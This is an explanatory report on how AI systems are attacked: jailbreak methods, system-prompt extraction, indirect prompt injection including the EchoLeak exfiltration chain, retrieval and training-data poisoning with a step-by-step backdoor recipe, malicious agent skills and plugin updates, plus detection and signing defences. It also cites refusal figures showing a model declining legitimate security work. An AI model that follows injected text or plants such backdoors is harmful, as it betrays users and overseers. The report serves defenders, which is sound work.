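Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. A database engine treats commands and values differently, so developers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritise the system prompt, or mark retrieved text as data, but these measures only reduce the chance that it will follow the wrong text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was, and he warns that security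 staff who know the older problem may expect a fix that doesn't exist. His view is compatible with the NIST taxonomy, which compares the two to explain the cause.

David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix this flaw in conventional software, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and limit the harm it can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

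### Attacks by the user

The best-known direct attack is the jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ideas behind most handmade jailbreaks. The first is to create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character or to begin its response by agreeing. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a response that opens with agreement is more likely to comply. The second is to put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that was rare in its safety training, such as an encoding or a less common language. Some attackers also spread a request over several harmless-looking turns. A jailbreak gives the user what they wanted, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation, such as the target of a scam.

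In system-prompt extraction, the user gets the model to repeat its standing instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, did this to Microsoft's Bing Chat with a simple request. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a small fixed set of queries to extract more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. If the prompt was valuable, the vendor loses a trade secret. The same technique can extract the full text of documents that the vendor meant the model only to summarise, which also harms the people whose data the documents contain.

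A user can also misuse an agent's tools. In a 2025 competition, an attacker got an agent to pull up another patient's medical record, according to The Decoder. The agent had access to a record that the user had no permission to see, so it acted as a confused deputy for its own user.

Eykholt and colleagues found more serious problems on a platform where customers built their own agents. Users could run arbitrary code on the vendor's servers, either by asking the model to write it or by using a debugging interface that bypassed the model. Refusal training cannot prevent the second kind of attack. On the servers, the testers found security certificates, internal network addresses and data left over from earlier sessions, so one customer could have read another's files.

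Some hostile users need neither a jailbreak nor any knowledge of the model, because models do not refuse every plainly malicious request. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), which reports tests of the new model, Opus 5 refused 89.00% of runs on 61 malicious cyber requests, each tried ten times with the product's additional safeguards switched off. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more, at 92.37%, but it completed only 91.55% of the legitimate security tasks, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5. A refusal rate is therefore hard to judge without the matching figure for legitimate work.

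### Repeated attempts

A direct attacker sees the response and can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

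Attempts are rarely independent, though, because some targets are easier than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts now succeeds in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or about 43%, of scenarios. The formula always overestimates when success rates differ in this way, because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios where attacks never succeed. Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies each failure may do better on later attempts.

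Measured rates are therefore more useful than the formula. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attacked Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

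### From planted content to a loss

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and demonstrated many of the kinds of attack that followed. Planted text could make a chatbot waste time on a pointless task, stop it from using its search function, or get it to coax a user into revealing their name and then send the name to the attacker. They also described an email that instructs a mail assistant to send copies of the email to the user's contacts.

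Most indirect attacks that end in a tool call follow the same sequence:

1. The attacker puts text where the system is likely to read it. This may take no more than sending an email or editing a public page.
2. The software fetches the text, either because the user asks about that item or because a search ranks it as relevant to the user's question.
3. The text enters the context window next to the user's request, and the model's output follows the attacker's instruction.
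4. The software turns that output into a tool call and runs it with the permissions of the user or the vendor.
5. Data leaves the organisation, or a file, payment or setting changes. If the final response looks normal, the user may not notice.

Each step has to succeed, so a defender can stop the attack at any of them. The attacker usually has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has.

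### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the sequence in a widely used product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025).

Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711* describes an attack in which the attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a routine question, Copilot retrieved the email into its context. The instructions led it to gather internal data it could reach in the company's OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, and to put that data in a link to the attacker's server. Loading such a link sends the data to the server, and software that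 loads links automatically, as it does for images, sends it without a click. The attacker needed an email address to write to and some knowledge of how Copilot retrieves and displays content, but no account with the victim's organisation.

Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces the vulnerability record, which gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score is calculated from a vector of eight fields, which record that the attack works over a network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor any action by the user. Its effects extend beyond the vulnerable component (S:C, "scope changed"), with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. The "no action" rating slightly understates the user's role, since the employee has to ask Copilot something,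 though they need not open the email. Three further fields rate exploitation as unproven, the fix as official and the report as confirmed.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* gives a second score, 7.5, with scope unchanged and no impact on integrity. Under the CVSS formula, the change of scope alone lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2, and the change to integrity lowers it to 7.5. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether Copilot's access to mail and files lies inside or outside the vulnerable component. A buyer would be mistaken to read the lower score as evidence of a less dangerous attack.

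Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the record became public on 11 June. Field Effect reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. Customers did not need to install a patch or do anything else, which was convenient, but they had to trust Microsoft that the fix worked.

Simon Willison's Weblog attributes such thefts to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. If a product needs the first two, the vendor should be able to explain to a buyer how it controls the third.

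### Poisoning a retrieval store

EchoLeak depended on a search picking the attacker's email. Many products have a retrieval store, a collection of documents that the software searches whenever a user asks a question. The software usually converts the question and each passage into vectors, then fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. To poison the store, an attacker needs a passage whose vector is close to that of a likely question and whose text steers the model's answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite Phantom, a method that can achieve several goals with a single poisoned document.

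*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun) separates attacks on indexing, when the software adds documents to the store, from attacks on retrieval, when it chooses among them. A document poisoned at indexing can affect every user whose question retrieves it until someone removes it. Anyone can contribute such a document if the store draws on a public wiki or forum, but a closed collection may require an insider. The model's weights don't change, so deleting the document ends the attack unless its effects have already spread to other records.

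A poisoned passage can do harm without containing an instruction. A false statement that a supplier has changed its bank account could misdirect a payment, and a filter for hidden commands would not catch it. The vendor has to control who can add documents and show the user where an answer came from. The software should also check the user's permissions before it retrieves anything, or an ordinary question may return a document the user has no right to read.

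### Two public competitions

The largest public measurements come from competitions organised by Gray Swan. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with nearly 2,000 participants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Kolter and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3% of attempts. Participants could see the results of their attacks but had no access to the weights of the proprietary models. The scenarios covered both direct and indirect attacks, so the overall rate is not specific to either.

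Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from selected attacks, and nearly every agent and policy they tested failed on it. But by mid-2026 Anthropic had retired the benchmark from its system cards, because its recent models resisted almost all of the attacks and the scores no longer distinguished between them. A vendor who quotes a good score on a fixed set of attacks should also say when the set was compiled.

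*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers only indirect attacks. In the study, 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final response gave the user no sign of it. Of all attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3.2%. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that called tools through text (4.82%), followed by agents operating a graphical screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%).

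These attackers saw the whole conversation up to the attack, the exact action they had to cause and the tools the agent had already used, though not the full tool definitions. They could also watch the agent's response and revise the attack before submitting it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers rarely have this much information, and they treat the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the rates are averages over every attempt, including those of beginners, so they do not bound what a skilled attacker can do. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

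The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37. The per-scenario rate is closer to the risk a buyer faces from determined attackers who have time to keep trying.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran a selection of successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks selected for their success against Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker may therefore benefit from developing an attack on the most resistant model available and then using it on others. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against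 nine models. The study ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and employees of all three companies are among its co-authors, although participants did not know which model they were attacking.

### Rates in system cards

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 uses a successor to this test, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. The attacker has no specific knowledge of the model, because the attacks are fixed texts from an earlier competition. The last column below shows the success rate that 15 independent attempts would give, calculated from the rate for one attempt.

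| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three measured rates fall below the independent prediction, by the widest margin for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. This choice favours the competitors, if anyone. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and published it in a document accompanying its own product. Anthropic also warns in the card that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security, for the reason covered earlier under adaptive attacks.

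Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. According to VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026), none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. A later card tested Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment with an adaptive attack tool, and 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 card. Coding may have looked safer in the earlier card because the attack was weaker, so a buyer cannot treat the difference between the two cards as a trend.

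Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios for Opus 5 working in a browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement, but the true success rate of attacks could still be up to about 2.3% (at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample of real use). The result also comes from Anthropic's own software, so a vendor that runs the same model in a different agent, with other tools and without Anthropic's filters, needs its own measurement.

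### Defences against a hostile user

A vendor can train a model to refuse, and can also act against the attacker's account. Vassilev and colleagues list identity checks, monitoring, suspensions, query limits and withholding token probabilities. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 suggest that a cap of ten attempts instead of a hundred would have cut the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 33.6%. An attacker with several accounts can get around the cap, and honest users with heavy workloads will run into it.

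For tools, the most reliable measure is to run every call with the user's permissions. The agent that revealed another patient's record could not have done so if the database had checked the user's permissions. This check runs in ordinary software and works no matter what the model outputs.

Most of these measures do little against an indirect attacker. The account belongs to the victim, so suspending it would punish the wrong person. Refusal training is also of little help, because the action the attacker wants can look normal. In one scenario of the 2026 competition, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. A user might legitimately ask for the same thing, so only the origin of the request makes it an attack.

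### Defences against planted content

One defence helps the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, through training or markers around retrieved content. Such measures stop some attacks, although Nasr and colleagues beat the published versions they tested. Another defence adds separate filters. Some of Anthropic's products inspect tool results before the model acts on them and use a second classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% only if their failures were independent. A single text may fool both, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors can fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Opus 4.8 in coding by about 70%, but cut the rate of success within 200 attempts on Opus 4.6's graphical interface by only about 27%.

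Limiting permissions does not depend on recognising the attack. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion. When a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to those of that party. A mail assistant that has just read a stranger's message should be able to do no more than the stranger could. This makes the assistant less useful, because many buyers want one so that it can read a message and act on it.

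The limits also have to hold at the operating system level. The GitHub assistant could run only approved commands, but Eykholt and colleagues found that some of these could start other commands, and used them to take control of the machine. From there they could reach stored copies of other customers' projects. The machine still needed to be isolated from the network and other customers' data, even with a list of approved command names.

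Asking the user to confirm an action helps only if the user can see what they are approving. The GitHub assistant's developers treated the owner's tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. But formatting can hide text in the displayed version of an issue while leaving it in the version the model receives. A confirmation is more informative when ordinary software displays the exact recipient, amount or command, because a compromised model could write a misleading summary. Frequent confirmations still wear people down. Confirmations also don't stop a direct attacker, who will approve the action.

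*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which combines separation with limits on tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and forward it to the accounts department. One model sees only this request and writes a short program to search the mailbox, extract the invoice and send it to accounts. A second model reads the emails and extracts the requested values, but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, records where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. An instruction hidden in an email can corrupt an extracted value, but it cannot add a step to the program. If a corrupted value would send the invoice to an unknown address, the policy can block the call.

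The guarantee is possible because it concerns the software around the models and needs no proof of how a model will respond to hostile text. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, while an undefended system completed 84%. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and the user has to confirm calls that a policy cannot settle. Planted text can still make a summary false, since the second model has to read it, and the approach fits poorly when a user wants an assistant to carry out whatever an email asks.

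## Attacks through the supply chain

A supply-chain attacker alters a dataset, model, package or other part of a system before the system runs, or when someone installs or updates that part. The attacker may never send the finished system any input, or even know which companies use it. One altered part can reach every product that depends on it.

An attacker's position depends on when they influence the system, so the same web page can be used in two different attacks. The page's author is a supply-chain attacker if a developer's crawler collects the page for training, and an indirect attacker if an agent reads it while answering a user's question. A vendor's employee who overwrites stored weights is also a supply-chain attacker.

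Some organisations can't see much of their own AI supply chain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop. About 14 of them (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and about five (28%) said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The sample was small and made up of people interested enough in the subject to attend, so the survey shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

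### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means altering training data or weights so that the trained model misbehaves. Often the attacker wants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. To plant one through training data, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and the behaviour it should cause.
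2. They write documents in which that behaviour follows the trigger.
3. They put the documents where the developer will collect them, for example on a public website or among the examples that a contractor supplies for fine-tuning.
4. During training, the model predicts each document token by token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. On the poisoned documents, this strengthens the link between trigger and behaviour. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the link directly.
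5. Someone gives the trigger to the finished model. The attacker can do this as a user, or by planting the trigger in content that the system will read.

A backdoor may need a second attacker position before it does any harm. Until then, the model behaves normally, and ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger that activates the backdoor.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the clean data.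 They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack did not work with 100 documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

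For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An earlier study had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is only roughly constant. Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most, but the attacker needed more of them when many fell in the same training batch. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and that it gets fewer when the examples are concentrated in fewer batches.

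These experiments do not show that 250 documents can make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that mostly affects availability. Souly and colleagues also implanted a more harmful backdoor, which made a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but only during fine-tuning. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether a similar number of documents could implant that behaviour during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They also did not test backdoors that make an agent misuse its tools.

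Souly and colleagues also did not put the pretrained models through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Earlier studies of whether backdoors survive later training are inconclusive. Souly and colleagues say that they have not demonstrated an attack from start to finish. Their result is still worrying for developers who collect text from the open web, because it removes the main reason to think that scale protects them.

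Attackers can also poison training data after it is collected. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes several ways to poison data at this stage. Some datasets contain links instead of the material itself, so whoever controls a linked site can change what the next developer downloads. An attacker inside the training infrastructure can change the mixture weights, which set how often training samples from each source, without editing any document. If a developer draws 5% of examples from forums, raising that share gives anyone who posts there more influence.

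### Tampered weights and adapters

A vendor that builds on a public model inherits whatever that model's weights contain. An attacker can fine-tune a good model on poisoned data and publish the result under a plausible name. An attacker can do the same with less effort by using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. People share adapters much as they share plugins. CoSAI also warns of insiders who alter a checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, and then force the run to restart from it.

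A model file can carry an attack that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. Developers have often stored weights in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a program loads the file. A malicious pickle file can therefore take over the server before the model produces any output. Vendors can prevent this by accepting only formats that store data without executable code.

A common check on a downloaded model is to compare its digest, a short value that a hash function computes from the file, with the one the developer published. Any change to the file will in practice change the digest, so a match shows that the vendor has the same file the developer hashed. But the check can't detect a backdoor that poisoned data put into the weights during training, because the backdoor was already there when the developer hashed them.

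A hash alone doesn't prove where model weights came from, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash printed beside it. Proof of origin requires a digital signature, which the developer makes with a private key and the vendor checks with a public key from a source it trusts. The signature shows who released the weights and that they have not changed since, but they could already have contained a backdoor when the developer signed them.

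### What backdoor detectors find

To find a backdoor, a defender has to examine the model itself. This is hard because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner gets around this by exploiting memorisation. It samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, which should make the model reproduce some of the poisoned training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, where the output varies. With only 13 clean models,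 the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence, if those models were representative).

Sampling can also miss the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the backdoored model was related to the trigger. The experiment covered a single backdoor and tested only the sampling step, not the whole scanner, but it shows why a thematic trigger may be harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

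Another way to detect backdoors is to examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Once corrected for the overall size of the weight changes, the method flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models. The original false-alarm rate was measured only on models trained with one recipe, so it was weak evidence about models trained differently. For one model family, the detection threshold is based on a single clean model.

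When backdoors are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports a detector for adapters to image-generating models that finds 96.55% of backdoored adapters and wrongly flags 10.95% of clean ones. Suppose a company scans 1,000 adapters, of which 10 have a backdoor. The detector would find nine or ten of these, but it would also flag about 108 of the 990 clean adapters. Someone would have to investigate every alarm, though only about 8% would be real.

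A buyer who can only query a vendor's model is in a weaker position to detect backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input, so that the conversation drifts and may come to include the trigger. Across six backdoored models, this method found a trigger in 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. Its best result was 10 triggers in 142 iterations, but neither method found a trigger in one of the six models. On clean models, the loop method raised only two false alarms in 1,185 iterations.

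Third-party weights are therefore worth scanning for backdoors, but a negative result mostly rules out the kinds the scanner was built to find. The published tests cover fairly small models, and few include backdoors designed to evade the scanner. Adaptive attacks weakened defences against prompt injection, and detection rates will probably also fall against an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

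### Software packages

AI products also depend on ordinary software libraries, which in turn depend on others. An attacker who alters one of these indirect dependencies can reach vendors that don't know they use it. Package managers often run code during installation, so the attack may succeed before anyone uses the package.

PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks, had such an incident between 25 and 30 December 2022. According to Plexal and GCSCC, attackers mimicked a genuine PyTorch component by uploading a package called "torchtriton" to PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The package entered PyTorch's nightly builds, the daily test versions that some developers install, and stole data from their environments, so the attackers did not need to break into PyTorch or touch a model.

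Agents give attackers another way to get a malicious package installed. Language models sometimes invent names for packages that don't exist. *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these names are predictable and recur across models. An attacker can register a likely name, and an agent that later tries to install that package gets the attacker's code instead of an error message.

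### Tool servers and agent skills

Agents also install components written largely in natural language. A tool server supplies an agent with tools and a description of what each one does. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as editing presentations. The model treats a skill's documentation as guidance, so a malicious author can influence the agent through the text as well as the scripts.

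*Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHavoc, a large-scale campaign in which attackers published malicious skills on the skill marketplace of OpenClaw, a popular agent. Developers who installed these skills gave the code the same access to their machines that the agent had. The skills secretly sent out cloud credentials and took control of development environments. An attacker with stolen cloud credentials can reach systems that the agent never touched.

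*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents act on a malicious skill. Qu and colleagues hid harmful operations in the code examples and configuration templates of skill documentation, which agents tend to copy when they write code. Experts wrote 81 such skills, and a language model expanded the set to 1,070 in 15 categories of attack. Qu and colleagues then gave each agent a routine request that called for the skill, and recorded whether it refused, wrote the harmful code, or wrote and ran it.

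The tests covered eight combinations of model and agent framework (the software around the model). Some runs crashed or timed out, so the table gives the share of runs in which the agent executed the harmful code both for all runs and for completed runs only.

| Framework | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code, all runs | Ran it, all runs | Ran it, completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
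| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 71.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

GLM-4.7 ran the harmful code about 11 times as often in the OpenHands framework, which relies on the model to refuse, as in Claude Code, which has its own protections. A vendor therefore can't show that its product resists malicious skills just by naming the model it uses. Codex looks best in the first column of results partly because 61% of its runs failed for technical reasons. The completed runs may not be typical of the rest, but the failures shouldn't be counted as successful defences.

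These rates apply only once the agent has loaded the skill, so they don't reflect the difficulty of getting someone to install it. That may not be hard, since Qu and colleagues describe one public marketplace with more than 631,000 skills and no mandatory security review. The rates might also differ for a real attacker's mix of skills, because the 1,070 skills are variations on 81 originals, nearly half of them in a single category.

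Plain instructions to do something harmful never worked in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, while the hidden operations ran in 2.3% of cases. Static analysis, which examines files without running them, caught 90.7% of the skills, and 2.5% got past both the analysis and the model's refusals. In a marketplace that anyone can upload to, an attacker could keep submitting variations until one gets past both. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to the developers of the four frameworks, which led to four confirmed security issues and two fixes.

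### Where the supply chain ends

A hostile skill and a hostile email both influence a model through text, but their positions can be distinguished by how the text arrived. A tool description belongs to the supply chain when it arrives by installation or update, and to the indirect position when it arrives as content during a task. If an installed search tool returns a web page with hidden instructions, the attack is indirect because the tool itself is working correctly.

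Some sources define the supply chain more broadly. CoSAI lists indirect prompt injection among its supply-chain threats. Yang and colleagues go further and describe anyone who plants content for an agent to find as a "runtime supplier". They have a point, since an agent that gathers information and tools as it works depends on outsiders nobody vetted in advance. In their example, an AI travel agent reads a blog post that recommends a Python library for getting a hotel discount, then downloads and runs the library.

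The narrower rule is still more useful for choosing defences. A vendor can review, approve and pin a component (fix it to one version) before using it, but can't do this for every web page an agent might read. Under this rule, the blog post in the travel example is an indirect attack, and the library is a supply-chain attack that the blog post made possible. A vendor could stop the first by limiting what the agent does after reading strangers' text, or the second by allowing only approved packages.

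A harder case is a tool that changes after someone has approved it. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with plugins for agent frameworks. The attacker first publishes a harmless plugin and later issues an update that adds a hook, a command the framework runs automatically at events such as the start of a session. In Claude Code, the updated plugin loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval again.

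The attack had its full intended effect in 77.0% of 1,000 runs across seven frameworks, with a high of 92.5% on one framework. No model explicitly blocked a run. The framework runs the hook itself and the model does not control whether the command executes, so refusal training cannot prevent it. Three static defences together missed 47.5% of the malicious files. Li and colleagues assume that the victim has installed the plugin and received the update, so the figures do not measure how many users an attacker would reach.

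Under the rule, this is a supply chain attack because the change arrived by update. The failure was that the framework applied the user's approval of one version to the next. If the framework compared each new version with the approved one and asked for approval again when commands or permissions changed, the user would at least have a chance to notice.

The rule is harder to apply to tool servers that run on someone else's machines. The server's owner can change a tool's description at any time, and the agent picks up the new text when it next connects, even though the customer has installed nothing. It makes sense to count this as an update, because the new description defines what the tool is for and still applies in later tasks. The text the tool returns when called is content, and an attack there is indirect. The customer can store a hash of the approved description and block the tool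 if the description changes. But the owner can also change the tool's code without changing its description, which no check on the customer's side will reveal.

### The vendor's own suppliers

The same loss of control affects buyers whose vendor uses a model hosted by another company. The vendor never receives the weights, so it can't hash or scan them, and it may not learn when the host replaces the model. The host also relies on cloud providers, container images and monitoring software. CoSAI notes that such a provider can change its configuration without notice, in ways its customers may not be able to detect.

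Most of these hosts serve many customers on shared machines, and poor separation between them could expose one customer's data to another. A compromised supplier can also pass an attack down the chain through its normal releases. In a 2020 attack that Plexal and GCSCC cite, attackers inserted malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, a software company that many governments and corporations used. Because the update came from SolarWinds, customers who checked only its origin would have accepted it. A buyer therefore needs to know who the vendor's suppliers are as well as how the vendor protects its own code.

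### Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials

Vendors can document much of the supply chain. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signed claims, in which a named party vouches for something about a model. A bill of materials lists a product's components, such as models, datasets and software packages.

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity claim | The files are the ones a named party signed | Whether they already contained a backdoor |
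| Provenance claim | The signer states which process and inputs produced the model | Whether the statement is true and the inputs were clean |
| Property claim | The signer states a property, such as a test score | How the model behaves outside the test |
| AI bill of materials | The components that the vendor lists | Whether the list is complete and the components are safe |

A model usually consists of several files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens. To sign it, the developer hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, known as a manifest. The vendor checks the signature, hashes its own copies and compares the results with the manifest. It should do this just before loading the model, because someone could alter the files after the download. Developers should sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because a signature made only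 at publication would also cover any changes an insider made in between.

If the vendor then fine-tunes the model, the new weights no longer match the developer's signature. The vendor has to sign its own version and link it to the earlier record. Without that link, a buyer who sees a valid signature on the final model can't tell which model the vendor started from.

A signature alone doesn't show how the developer made the model. Google (2023) proposed recording this with SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for documenting how software is built. The build system writes and signs the record, which includes all the inputs, so the buyer doesn't have to rely on an employee's memory. For a model, the inputs would include the datasets, the training code and any earlier model it was built on.

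Even an accurate record may miss the attacks described above. A provenance claim for the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments could list every source correctly without revealing that 250 documents contained a trigger. A property claim can also be accurate and miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can score well on any test that omits the trigger.

Bills of materials and provenance records are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find a poisoned dataset or a malicious package, a vendor can use a complete bill of materials to look up which products contain it, and provenance records to identify which models need retraining. Without these records, the vendor may have to search every system by hand or guess which ones are affected.

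CoSAI sometimes overstates what signing does, as when it writes that signatures make producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". A signature protects a developer from blame for changes that others made later, but if the model was already backdoored when the developer signed it, the signature proves that the backdoored model came from that developer.

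## What the attacker wants

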